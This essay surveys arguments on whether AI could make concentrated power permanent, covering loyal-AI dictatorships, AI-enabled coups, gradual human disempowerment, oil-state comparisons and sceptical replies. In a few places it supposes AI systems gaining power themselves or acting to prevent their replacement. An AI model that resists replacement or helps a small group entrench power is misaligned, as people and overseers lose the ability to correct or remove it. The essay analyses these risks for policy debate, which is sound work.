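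Rebellions succeed when the army and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Loyal AI would neither join a rebellion nor stand aside, and a ruler with far more machines than subjects would be very hard to beat.

### Designed successors, defence and space

The ruler in this argument has subjects who might want to remove her. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would more likely rule subjects it had designed to approve of it. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose makers would choose their preferences, and governments might one day choose the preferences of human children too. The ruler would not need surveillance if she knew that nobody would ever rebel.

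A free society could make the same mistake. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its children to share its morals might end that progress without meaning to.

MacAskill also expects people to be able to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence, and a party loyalist could prove her devotion by ensuring it never changed. If a dictator did the same, her subjects would lose one of their last hopes of release, which is that she might eventually have doubts and resign.

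Longer lifespans would strengthen a ruler's motive to stay in power. A ruler who expects to die at eighty has little reason to secure his regime for a thousand years unless he cares about his legacy. If he expected to live for all of that time, he would benefit from it himself.

Technological maturity could also come surprisingly soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the ten years after AI first does as much research as all human scientists. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year, and they calculate that the decade would bring progress that would take more than 300 years at the current rate. Physical experiments and equipment shortages would slow this, but they still expect at least a century's worth of progress.

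The argument so far has assumed that the ruler needs a world government. Her rule could also become permanent without one under defence-dominance, where holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare each favoured defenders for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, no new weapon would come along to remove it. Several regimes could then coexist indefinitely, each secure within its own borders.

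Space would make early dominance matter more, because star systems may be especially easy to defend. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours the sun gives off enough energy to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. If whoever reached a star system first could keep it, the groups that were strongest when the first craft left could control almost all resources forever. If governments auctioned the stars instead, the richest groups at the time would have the same advantage.

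### Lock-in escape velocity

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group gain power without broad human cooperation. Coup plotters have needed soldiers to carry out the coup and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them might refuse or give the plan away. If AI could do that work and obeyed only a few people, the plotters would need far fewer accomplices. The same AI could then help keep them in power.

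A new ruler would not need every stabilising technology at the start. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, she could first secure her rule for a few decades, then use that time to develop more reliable AI and extend her rule to a few centuries. Whether she could keep extending it indefinitely, and so reach "lock-in escape velocity", depends on how fast her risk of losing power falls.

Suppose her first period in power lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If her risk of falling is 20% in the first period, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, halving each time, then her chance of never falling is

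0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

If the ruler's risk of losing power stays at 20% in every period, she is certain to fall eventually, because her chance of survival is multiplied by 0.8 each period and approaches zero.

Even if a ruler's risk of losing power shrinks every period, she may still be certain to fall eventually. She has a chance of staying in power forever only if the risks from all periods add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each period, the total never exceeds 40%. But if the risk is 20% divided by the number of the period (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), the total grows without limit and she is certain to fall.

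| Risk of falling in each period | Chance of lasting 17 periods (1.3 million years) | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 2% | 0 |
| 20% divided by the number of the period | 49% | 0 |
| Halves each time, but never goes below 1% | 58% | 0 |
| Halves each time | 65% | 65% |

A ruler who can never get her risk below 1% per period must fall eventually, yet she is more likely than not to last over a million years. Such a minimum might come from a flaw that all copies of her AI share, since making more copies would not remove it. Literal permanence is therefore a much stricter standard than her subjects have reason to care about. These figures depend heavily, however, on each period being twice as long as the last. Even the ruler who faces a constant 20% risk per period has to halve her yearly risk from one period to the next.

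In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill adds that this process does not require a grand plan. A group might at first want only to stay in power, and decide years later to make particular laws permanent. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the means to rule indefinitely. A society that wanted to keep its options open could use the same process. The leading country might pause AI development for one month, find during that month that it needed another, and keep extending the pause for as long as necessary.

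### What the case assumes

The argument requires reliably loyal AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant ruler would find such AI easier to build than developers in a competitive market would. Human-level AI would be enough for her, and because she could ban rival systems, her own could be slow and expensive. But she would have these advantages only once she was dominant. Before then, to keep up with her competitors, she might have to rely on AI she understood poorly.

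*Algorithmic A-Legality (2025)* argues that AI will not be truly loyal to authoritarian regimes. AI lacks the emotions that make people fear punishment, so a regime cannot discipline it as it would an army officer. The paper also argues that automation will leave many citizens jobless and resentful. The point about punishment matters little if the regime can reset its AI instead of threatening it, and jobless citizens are less dangerous to a ruler who does not need their labour. The paper's more serious objection is that AI will develop in ways that its owners can neither predict nor align with their values. If so, the ruler's plan fails, though power might pass to the AI rather than to her subjects.

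The ruler must also get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country do this, but Caplan thought it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough, given modern communications. MacAskill thinks AI progress could accelerate so sharply that even a small lead would soon become decisive. The rest of the case for a world dictatorship depends on the point they disagree about, which is whether the feedback loop would extend the leader's advantage faster than rivals could catch up.

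The last question is whether anyone would want permanent power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want to build a regime they could not later change. MacAskill thinks that some people will probably try to control the future, because rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. Such cases show that rulers want to crush their current opponents, which is different from wanting to bind themselves for a million years. But lock-in escape velocity requires only that each generation of rulers, or the same ruler in each century, wants to stay in power a while longer.

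Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the arguments about storing values and suppressing rivals solid, but are less certain about making AI loyal and keeping it loyal. They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all progress and so avoid unfamiliar situations. A regime that lasted for trillions of years would have to leave Earth, and might meet stronger aliens.

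People who have estimated the likelihood give low numbers. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years at 5%. His estimate depends heavily on whether any countries remain outside that government. He lowered it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raised it to 25% if the number falls to one. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a chance below 1%, based on a highly simplified calculation.

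## The case that people could lose their leverage without any seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. Companies, governments and other institutions would replace people with AI one job at a time, because the AI was cheaper or better. Each replacement might make sense on its own, but together they would remove much of the reason institutions have to serve people. A would-be dictator with loyal AI, by contrast, would have to take power first, and somebody might stop her.

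A dictator is safest once she has no rivals left, whereas gradual disempowerment happens partly because rivals compete. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that insists on human officials and officers risks falling behind its neighbours.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence because institutions cannot work without them. States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A state that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights, and one that wanted a skilled workforce had a reason to build schools.

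Markets depend on people as workers and customers. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread, and ideas that badly damaged their believers tended to disappear along with the believers' communities. AI could write, recommend and even consume most culture, and a harmful ideology could then survive without many human followers.

The historical claim is only partly convincing. Slave owners needed the labour of the people they enslaved, and Stalin needed workers and soldiers. A ruler who needs people's work may force them to do it. A state that needs people will therefore not necessarily treat them well, though good treatment may still depend partly on that need.

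Workers' share of the economy is one rough measure of how much institutions still need them. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. Employees' pay and benefits alone are roughly half of US gross domestic income, which is lower partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their work. This narrower share has declined over the long run, but the decline does not by itself show that AI is replacing workers. Both figures are still far from the near-zero level that the argument describes.

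### From lost wages to lost bargaining power

If people lose their role in the economy, they could lose political influence as a result. As a hypothetical example, a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs and national income doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 |
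| Tax from profits | 8 | 32 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 69% | 27% |

Nobody has to be poorer. If the government gives workers the extra 18 it now collects, they have 46 to spend after tax, up from 42. But they have much less to bargain with. A general strike would once have stopped nearly all production, and with it nearly all tax revenue. Now it might cost the government little more than the 12 it collects from wages.

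Suppose the AI companies then ask the government to repeal a law that requires a human to approve every loan and insurance claim. They say they will otherwise build their next data centres abroad. The unions object, but they have lost most of their members. The government repeals the law, more jobs disappear, and wage tax falls to 6. The companies will be in an even stronger position when they make their next request.

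Culture could speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies can use their wealth to shape both policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The state could respond by regulating what AI tells people, but that would give it more control over what its citizens believe.

Voters could respond by taxing profits more heavily while they still have leverage. In the example, they could double the profits tax at the start, when taxes on wages still fund most of the government. The paper recommends progressive taxes on AI revenue but describes them as mostly a stopgap, because companies would have strong reasons to avoid them and countries without them might grow faster. Redistribution would also make people dependent on the state at a time when it relied on them less and less.

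Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, makes a similar point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She expects governments to redistribute some of the gains from AI, but she considers handouts a less secure source of power than labour, which people can withhold and which nobody can take from them without locking them up.

Spreading ownership might work better than handouts. If every citizen owned shares in the AI companies, their income would be a property right and they could vote on how the companies behaved. But shares are easy to confiscate, unlike the ability to work, so this protection depends on courts that the government obeys. Owners can also lose power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost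 power to entrepreneurs.

Taxes and shared ownership therefore seem a good way to keep people from becoming poor, but a weaker way to keep them from becoming powerless. They would still help people keep some power, since people with money can fund political parties, lawyers and newspapers. They are also much easier to introduce early, because a government that gets 69% of its revenue from wages can withstand losing a dispute with the AI companies, but one that gets 27% may not be able to.

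### Whose support a leader needs

Selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003), is a more general account of why leaders serve some people and neglect others. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders want to stay in power, so they spend money in whatever way best keeps that coalition loyal.

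Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. She can divide it among the people whose support she needs, or build a water system worth $300 to every person in the country. If she needs 10 million supporters, cash would give them only $100 each, so she builds the water system. If she needs only 1,000 generals and officials, she can give each of them $1 million, so she does that instead of building the water system.

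The theory also predicts that supporters will accept less if the leader can easily replace them. AI that could do the work of police, soldiers and tax collectors would make them all replaceable. A dictator could then rule with a smaller coalition and pay it less.

It is less clear that this applies to democracies. Qureshi objects that a president who needs half the votes still needs them after the voters have lost their jobs, and that governments do broadly represent retired and unemployed people, who can vote. Hadshar replies that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that AI could very quickly change what people believe, including about who deserves a vote. She would rather not depend on the goodwill of whoever ends up in charge. One could add that today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves, so their case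 may be a poor guide to a country where almost nobody works. But it does show that votes can protect people who have no labour to withhold, contrary to the simplest version of the argument.

Hadshar does not expect the United States to abolish elections, but in the 80,000 Hours interview she describes how they might stop mattering. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. The candidates compete to offer voters the most generous benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public thinks about questions such as whether AI systems should have rights.

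Courts could lose power in the same way. Hadshar asks how the Supreme Court and journalists will get and analyse information in ten or twenty years. If events move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, judges may have to rely on systems built by the companies whose conduct they are judging. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that if change is very rapid, elections could be too infrequent to have much influence.

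Qureshi doubts that people would trust what a company's AI told them about the company. Hadshar answers that people have learned which parts of the internet to trust, and believe plenty of what they read there. She accepts that very obvious bias might do less harm, because people would stop using the systems. Her account therefore needs bias that is strong enough to change decisions but too subtle for rival companies, foreign governments and independent researchers to expose. That may be possible if one company's AI is far ahead of the rest, but it is much harder to imagine if several companies have equally good systems and strong incentives to embarrass each other.

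### The comparison with oil states

Some writers call the danger of governments relying on AI revenue the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that seems to affect countries rich in oil or diamonds. Governments that rely on oil revenue do not need their people's taxes, and many of them treat their people badly. A government that relied on AI revenue might do the same.

Most research on oil and democracy is about whether oil helps dictatorships survive. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews this research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and public spending high, and pay the army enough to keep it loyal.

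In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) dispute the claim that dependence on oil or minerals undermines democracy. They followed countries over time instead of just comparing them with each other, because a country might have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. They found no sign of the effect. In the version published in 2011, they concluded that resources had either helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of 53 countries that relied on them.

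*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and found that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and at five times the rate when only larger producers were counted as oil countries. The paper also points out that Haber and Menaldo's oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but that countries without oil had become much more democratic.

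Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil industries whose profits had mostly gone to a few foreign companies. If they are right, the political damage comes from the government collecting the money, not from the oil itself. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by taxing AI, because a government that taxed AI profits heavily to support its citizens would resemble the oil states after nationalisation more than before it.

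Profitability matters too. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz, 2022) studied more than 3,800 major oil fields and found that only oil that was cheap to produce was associated with less democratic government. AI might likewise do less political harm if competition kept its profits low. Brooks and Kurtz also think researchers are perhaps further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which combines the results of many studies, finds that countries with oil are less democratic on average, but that the relationship varies considerably by region and institutions.

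The comparison has a more basic weakness when applied to rich democracies. Andersen and Ross tested whether oil stops dictatorships from becoming democracies, not whether it turns democracies into dictatorships. Brooks and Kurtz cite other research suggesting that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. If AI revenue did the same, it might help a democracy survive.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that has coped well with oil. It had strong institutions before the oil money arrived, but it also depends on oil less than most oil states do. Hadshar puts oil's share of government revenue at around 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's case therefore leaves open whether good institutions would be enough on their own, and Hadshar expects almost all government revenue to eventually come from AI.

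Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil can also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear for their own survival. A ruler who thinks his subjects might revolt has a reason to provide clinics even if he does not need their taxes. The intelligence curse would therefore be worst if AI also made revolts easy to suppress.

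The political effects of oil seem to be at least partly reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points compared with the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. The countries were still much less democratic than those without oil.

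This is encouraging in the case of oil, but the same escape may not exist for AI, which does not run out as an oil field does. Government revenue from AI could still fall if competition reduced profits or companies moved abroad. But by then the government might have few other sources of revenue, and its citizens might have few skills that anyone would pay for.

### How AI systems could become the entrenched party

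In Hadshar's account, an elite still benefits when the public loses control, and she thinks deliberate attempts to concentrate power are more worrying than impersonal forces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the elite could lose control too. Its members would be like the finance minister who still signs the papers but whose staff cannot work without AI agents. The AI systems themselves would then have the secure hold on power.

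Suppose, for example, that AI drafts a country's statutes for thirty years, and they become so complicated that nobody can follow them without AI. If parliament then decided that only humans should write laws, its members would have to ask the systems they want to replace what each new law would change. They could repeal everything and start again, but contracts, pensions and property titles would depend on the old statutes.

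People can depend on something and still control it. A city depends completely on its sewers and power grid, yet the council still decides where to build them, because infrastructure has no goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI systems don't want power either. If the institutions that hand over the most decisions to AI keep outcompeting the others, society will move in a direction that nobody chose, even while every AI does exactly what its user asks.

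This situation is closer to the island where everyone drives on the worse side of the road because nobody can gain by switching alone, so calling it rule by AI seems misleading. There is no ruler to overthrow, but nobody is determined to prevent a change either, and a government could try to organise one, as Britain's did with its coal wagons. Escape would be much harder if the AI systems had their own aims and acted to prevent their replacement, but the argument from gradual dependence does not show that they would.

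Returning to human control would also require people who still knew how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without AI was 21% lower than before. Park and colleagues' mathematical model of such losses illustrates how dependence might become hard to reverse, but it is not evidence that any society is close to that point.

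In the model, *H* is human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, which requires both practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and *ε*, set at 0.01, gives people a small ability to learn even with no existing skill. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

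In the simulations, people's skill collapses suddenly instead of declining steadily as AI improves. Average skill stays above 0.8 when AI is less than 80% as capable as a human expert, but it falls to about 0.59 at 85% and 0.16 at 90%. The loss accelerates because people who have lost skill have more reason to delegate, and so lose more. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

They also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation does not obviously support this. If everyone stopped using AI, learning would start very slowly and then accelerate. Rising from no skill to a skill level of 0.9 would take only about three times as long as rising from 0.5 to 0.9. In the model, it is harder to persuade people to stop using AI than for them to relearn the skill, because unskilled people keep handing work to any AI that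 does it better.

Regular practice works better than waiting for a crisis. In the simulations, when AI has 90% of expert ability, requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raises their average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two-fifths raises it to 0.53. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

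## The case that entrenched power stays reversible

A dictatorship run by loyal AI or a gradual slide into dependence on machines would become permanent only if it continued undisturbed for a very long time. Sceptics expect something to interrupt either one, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks it will be competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, which would give existing institutions time to adapt.

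### Hanson on competition

In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson describes the present world as the product of billions of years of competition to control the future. Species spread by producing descendants like themselves, and empires by making conquered peoples resemble their conquerors. He argues that anyone with plans for the distant future has rivals who will try to undermine those plans, and that most alliances lose this competition.

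Hanson also thinks that organisations are bad at long-term planning. Projects that cost over a billion dollars use up about 8% of world production, and they consistently run late, exceed their budgets and deliver less than promised. Investment returns have long been well above economic growth, but few organisations take advantage of them. A religious order that reinvested everything at 5% a year while the world economy grew at 3% would become about 47 times larger relative to that economy in two centuries. Hanson's preferred explanation is that cultures have not yet found a good general way to make long-term plans, and do not trust groups to carry them out or look after the money.

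This is good evidence about organisations made of people, but weaker evidence about loyal AI. If long-term plans fail because trustees steal, lose interest or pursue their own careers, a ruler with loyal AI trustees that did none of these things might succeed.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson calls it "completely wrong" to assume that long-term planners can control competition. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year, but it is less likely to survive for decades. The same might be true of a regime that banned risky inventions and spent heavily on checking its own AI, but only while it had rivals. If its economy started out equal to a neighbour's but grew at 2% a year instead of 3%, it would be 9% smaller than the neighbour's after ten years and 62% smaller after a century.

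In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither the stable values nor the control of the world that a permanent ruler would need. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson thinks only "foom", in which one AI improves so quickly that it overtakes everyone else combined, comes close to producing a permanent ruler, and he doubts it will happen. He expects that even a power that did dominate Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

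The comparisons with firms and software show that immortality alone would not make a regime permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rely on it alone, since their regime would also keep copies of its original AI and reset any AI that drifted. Firms change partly because their staff do, and software often stops working because people change the systems around it. A regime that controlled both its staff and those systems could prevent much of this. Hanson's doubts about foom are a stronger objection, because most of the argument for a permanent dictatorship depends on one ruler first becoming dominant.

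Hanson also allows an exception for a competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing type probably would not last long, because such governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow. He is more worried about futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be "quite effective at preventing the rise of rivals". His confidence that a world government would fall therefore depends on its being badly run. If AI made very large governments competent, he would seem to have the same reason to worry about them.

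### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century*, on his blog Cold Takes, suggested that this century could well lead to "highly stable civilizations" that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Hanson objected that competition between societies would keep them changing. In November 2021 Karnofsky published *Weak point in most important century*, which describes his earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy". He was far from confident in his reasoning, but wrote that most of the series held up without lock-in, and that this century could still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

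Like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Karnofsky still thinks technology could remove most of what has stopped rulers from keeping their societies unchanged. He accepts that competition between countries is an exception, because governments with complete control at home could still attack each other. That competition might end if one country gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, if space settlements were easy to defend, or if the great powers divided up the galaxy and found a way to enforce the agreement.

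Continued competition could also produce a predictable future. As Karnofsky reads him, Hanson expects population to grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive. No ruler would be secure in such a world, but the range of likely outcomes would be narrow, so the future would be locked in without anyone holding irreversible power.

Karnofsky answers people who think few societies would choose lock-in by arguing that a society would have to keep refusing it. An open society can change its mind later, but it may never get another chance to do so once it locks itself in. If an open society had a 5% chance of choosing lock-in each century, it would probably have chosen it within 14 centuries.

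The sceptics dispute the calculation's assumption that the lock-in holds. If each lock-in instead had a 50% chance of collapsing in any century, the society would be locked in only about 9% of the time over the long run.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean it is unimportant. They reject the common view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

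Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan splits diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation, and stresses the large gap between models and useful products. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

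Slow adoption of AI would weaken the loop between AI capability and political power. Suppose a company doubles the capability of its AI every year, but banks, hospitals and ministries take ten years to reorganise their work around each major advance. The company gains little power during those ten years, while competitors have time to copy it and courts and parliaments have time to respond.

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor largely kept to this view. In May they asked whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and urged readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". A June essay argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. But in July Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that as AI stopped being a cheap commodity, the businesses that use it risked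 being locked in.

Claims about what AI agents cannot yet do may go out of date within months. The argument that AI spreads slowly is more robust, because a hospital that gets a better model still has to retrain its staff and rewrite its contracts. But a leader may not need hospitals to adopt AI in order to entrench power. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for customers, and a security ministry can order the police to adopt a new surveillance system. So AI could spread fastest where it matters most to the feedback loop, even if it took decades to transform the rest of the economy.

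Slow diffusion would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include concentration of power and mass surveillance among the risks of normal AI. They would rather make society resilient than restrict advanced AI to a few developers, because they think such restrictions would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

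### Every permanent order so far has ended

Many rulers have claimed that their order would last forever, and none has yet been right. Institutions that survive may still change beyond recognition. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik points out that early Christians would probably consider at least many liberal forms of today's Christianity heretical. It seems natural to expect that an order set up by rulers with AI would also end or change in this way.

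MacAskill answers this objection by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. He thinks history could settle too, because the main causes of past upheaval may disappear. His book describes a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists among his contentious claims. But the ball settles only because nobody keeps spinning the wheel, and Hanson's view is, in effect, that competitors will keep causing upheaval.

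Past changes of power are evidence that entrenched power stays reversible only to the extent that the causes of those changes remain. If, for example, regimes of some type have had a 5% chance of falling each year, and AI loyal to the regime would remove nine-tenths of that risk, the chance would drop to 0.5% a year.

| | Without AI | With loyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of falling | 5% | 0.5% |
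| Average time in power | 20 years | 200 years |
| Chance of lasting a century | 0.6% | 61% |
| Chance of lasting a thousand years | almost none | 0.7% |

Past regimes' failures are weak evidence that a ruler with loyal AI would fall soon. Such a regime would probably outlast the generation that the historical record suggests. The record is better evidence that the regime would fall eventually, unless the ruler could keep reducing the remaining risk.

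Rulers can also learn from their predecessors' mistakes, as Caplan's 2005 Econlib post warned. Their opponents could study the same mistakes, of course.

History gives less reason to expect reversal when an arrangement has no ruler. Farming replaced hunting and gathering across most of the world, and very few societies ever went back. Nobody had to defend farming against a revolution, because it supported far more people. If dependence on AI is more like farming than like a dynasty, the fall of every past dynasty is weak evidence that people could end it.

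### Large systems fail in ways nobody foresaw

A world government that worked through billions of AI agents would be more complicated than any organisation in history, and its designers could not anticipate every failure. A software update might introduce a flaw into every police robot, or two departments' agents might work against each other for years before anyone noticed. Human dictators already struggle because frightened subordinates keep bad news from them.

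Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that governments already administer countries as large as China, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. AGI could make administration easier, since copies of a single boss could work in many places at once. They accept that a regime's AI would make mistakes. But they argue that a serious plot would probably need a long series of suspicious actions, and that the regime could fix each weakness it found.

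Suppose a plot needs ten steps, and the regime has a 30% chance of noticing each one. The plot would succeed about 3% of the time. If a hundred groups tried independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded, but only if the regime learned nothing from the plots it caught. A cyberattack that needed one step would have a 70% chance of going unnoticed. Complexity therefore threatens a regime most when a single failure can bring down the whole system.

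Complexity is also a problem for challengers, who usually know less about the system than the people running it. They would have to find a flaw, agree on a plan without revealing it, and then govern a country whose tax, food and power systems few people understood. A breakdown also wouldn't necessarily free anyone. It might cut off the public's electricity while the regime's own generators kept running, or let a rival official take over the same system. So even if complexity made a failure nearly certain, the ruler's opponents would still have to be able to exploit it.

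### Rivals and publics may combine

As a leader becomes more powerful, others have more reason to unite against it. Neighbouring states can form an alliance, competitors can share technology, and voters can demand that the government break up a company. This is a political version of Liebowitz and Margolis's point that people who see a bad lock-in coming can act to prevent it. Hanson suggested in a 2018 post that people would be motivated to act, since they seem much keener to join a fight than to help the world.

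Outsiders can help bring down a regime without fighting it. The legal scholar Ilya Somin notes that free societies did this in the Soviet bloc by example. But a world government would have no outsiders, so a reaction from abroad has to come before the leader controls the world.

Challengers may have to act early, because the cost of ending a company's dominance can grow faster than their resources. Suppose that cost is 20 units today, and opponents could together raise 100. If the cost doubles every two years and the opponents' resources grow by 5% a year, the cost will exceed their resources in a little over five years. Opponents who took three years to recognise the danger and another four to agree on who should pay would be too late. If the cost doubled only every four years, they would have about 13 years, so the same seven-year delay would still leave them time to act.

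Opponents may also disagree about whether there is anything to react to. An attempt to conquer the world would be hard to miss, but a company such as Hadshar's fictional Apex AI gains influence through contracts and advice that each look harmless. With gradual disempowerment, there may be no single actor to unite against.

A reaction against a dominant power could itself entrench power. In the passages that Hanson's 2022 review quotes, MacAskill suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox" in this, because society would have to lock in some institutions to avoid a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might itself bring about the permanent order MacAskill fears. An alliance against a leader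 in AI would face the same problem if it put all advanced AI under one authority. Its power would be easier to reverse if its members kept separate armies, courts and AI developers.

### Where the three positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

| Question | A dominant ruler could stay for good | People could gradually lose their leverage | Power stays reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
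| Do leads in AI grow? | Yes, perhaps until one actor dominates | They need not, since close competition also pushes people out | Probably not for long, because rivals compete and AI spreads slowly |
| How strongly do AI and political power reinforce each other? | Very strongly once AI replaces soldiers and officials | Strongly, as institutions stop needing people | Weakly or slowly, because institutions can adapt |
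| What ended entrenched power before? | Mainly foreign rivals, death, new technology and disloyal people | Largely people's ability to withhold work and support | Competition and failures that rulers could not prevent |
| Does AI change that? | Yes, if it is loyal | Yes, even if nobody seizes power | Only partly |

Evidence about whether leads in AI shrink or grow can affect the positions differently. If leads shrank quickly, a single world ruler would become much less likely, but gradual disempowerment, which close competition drives, might become more likely. If leads grew, Hanson's argument would look weaker because it relies on competition, but courts or insiders might still be able to stop the leader.

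The positions are also matters of degree. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, which would leave most of it unresolved. Hanson can imagine a world government competent enough to suppress its rivals. A sceptic could be wrong about the first two questions and still be right that power stays reversible, as long as AI left challengers one exit route they could realistically use.

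## Whether a lead in AI grows or gets competed away

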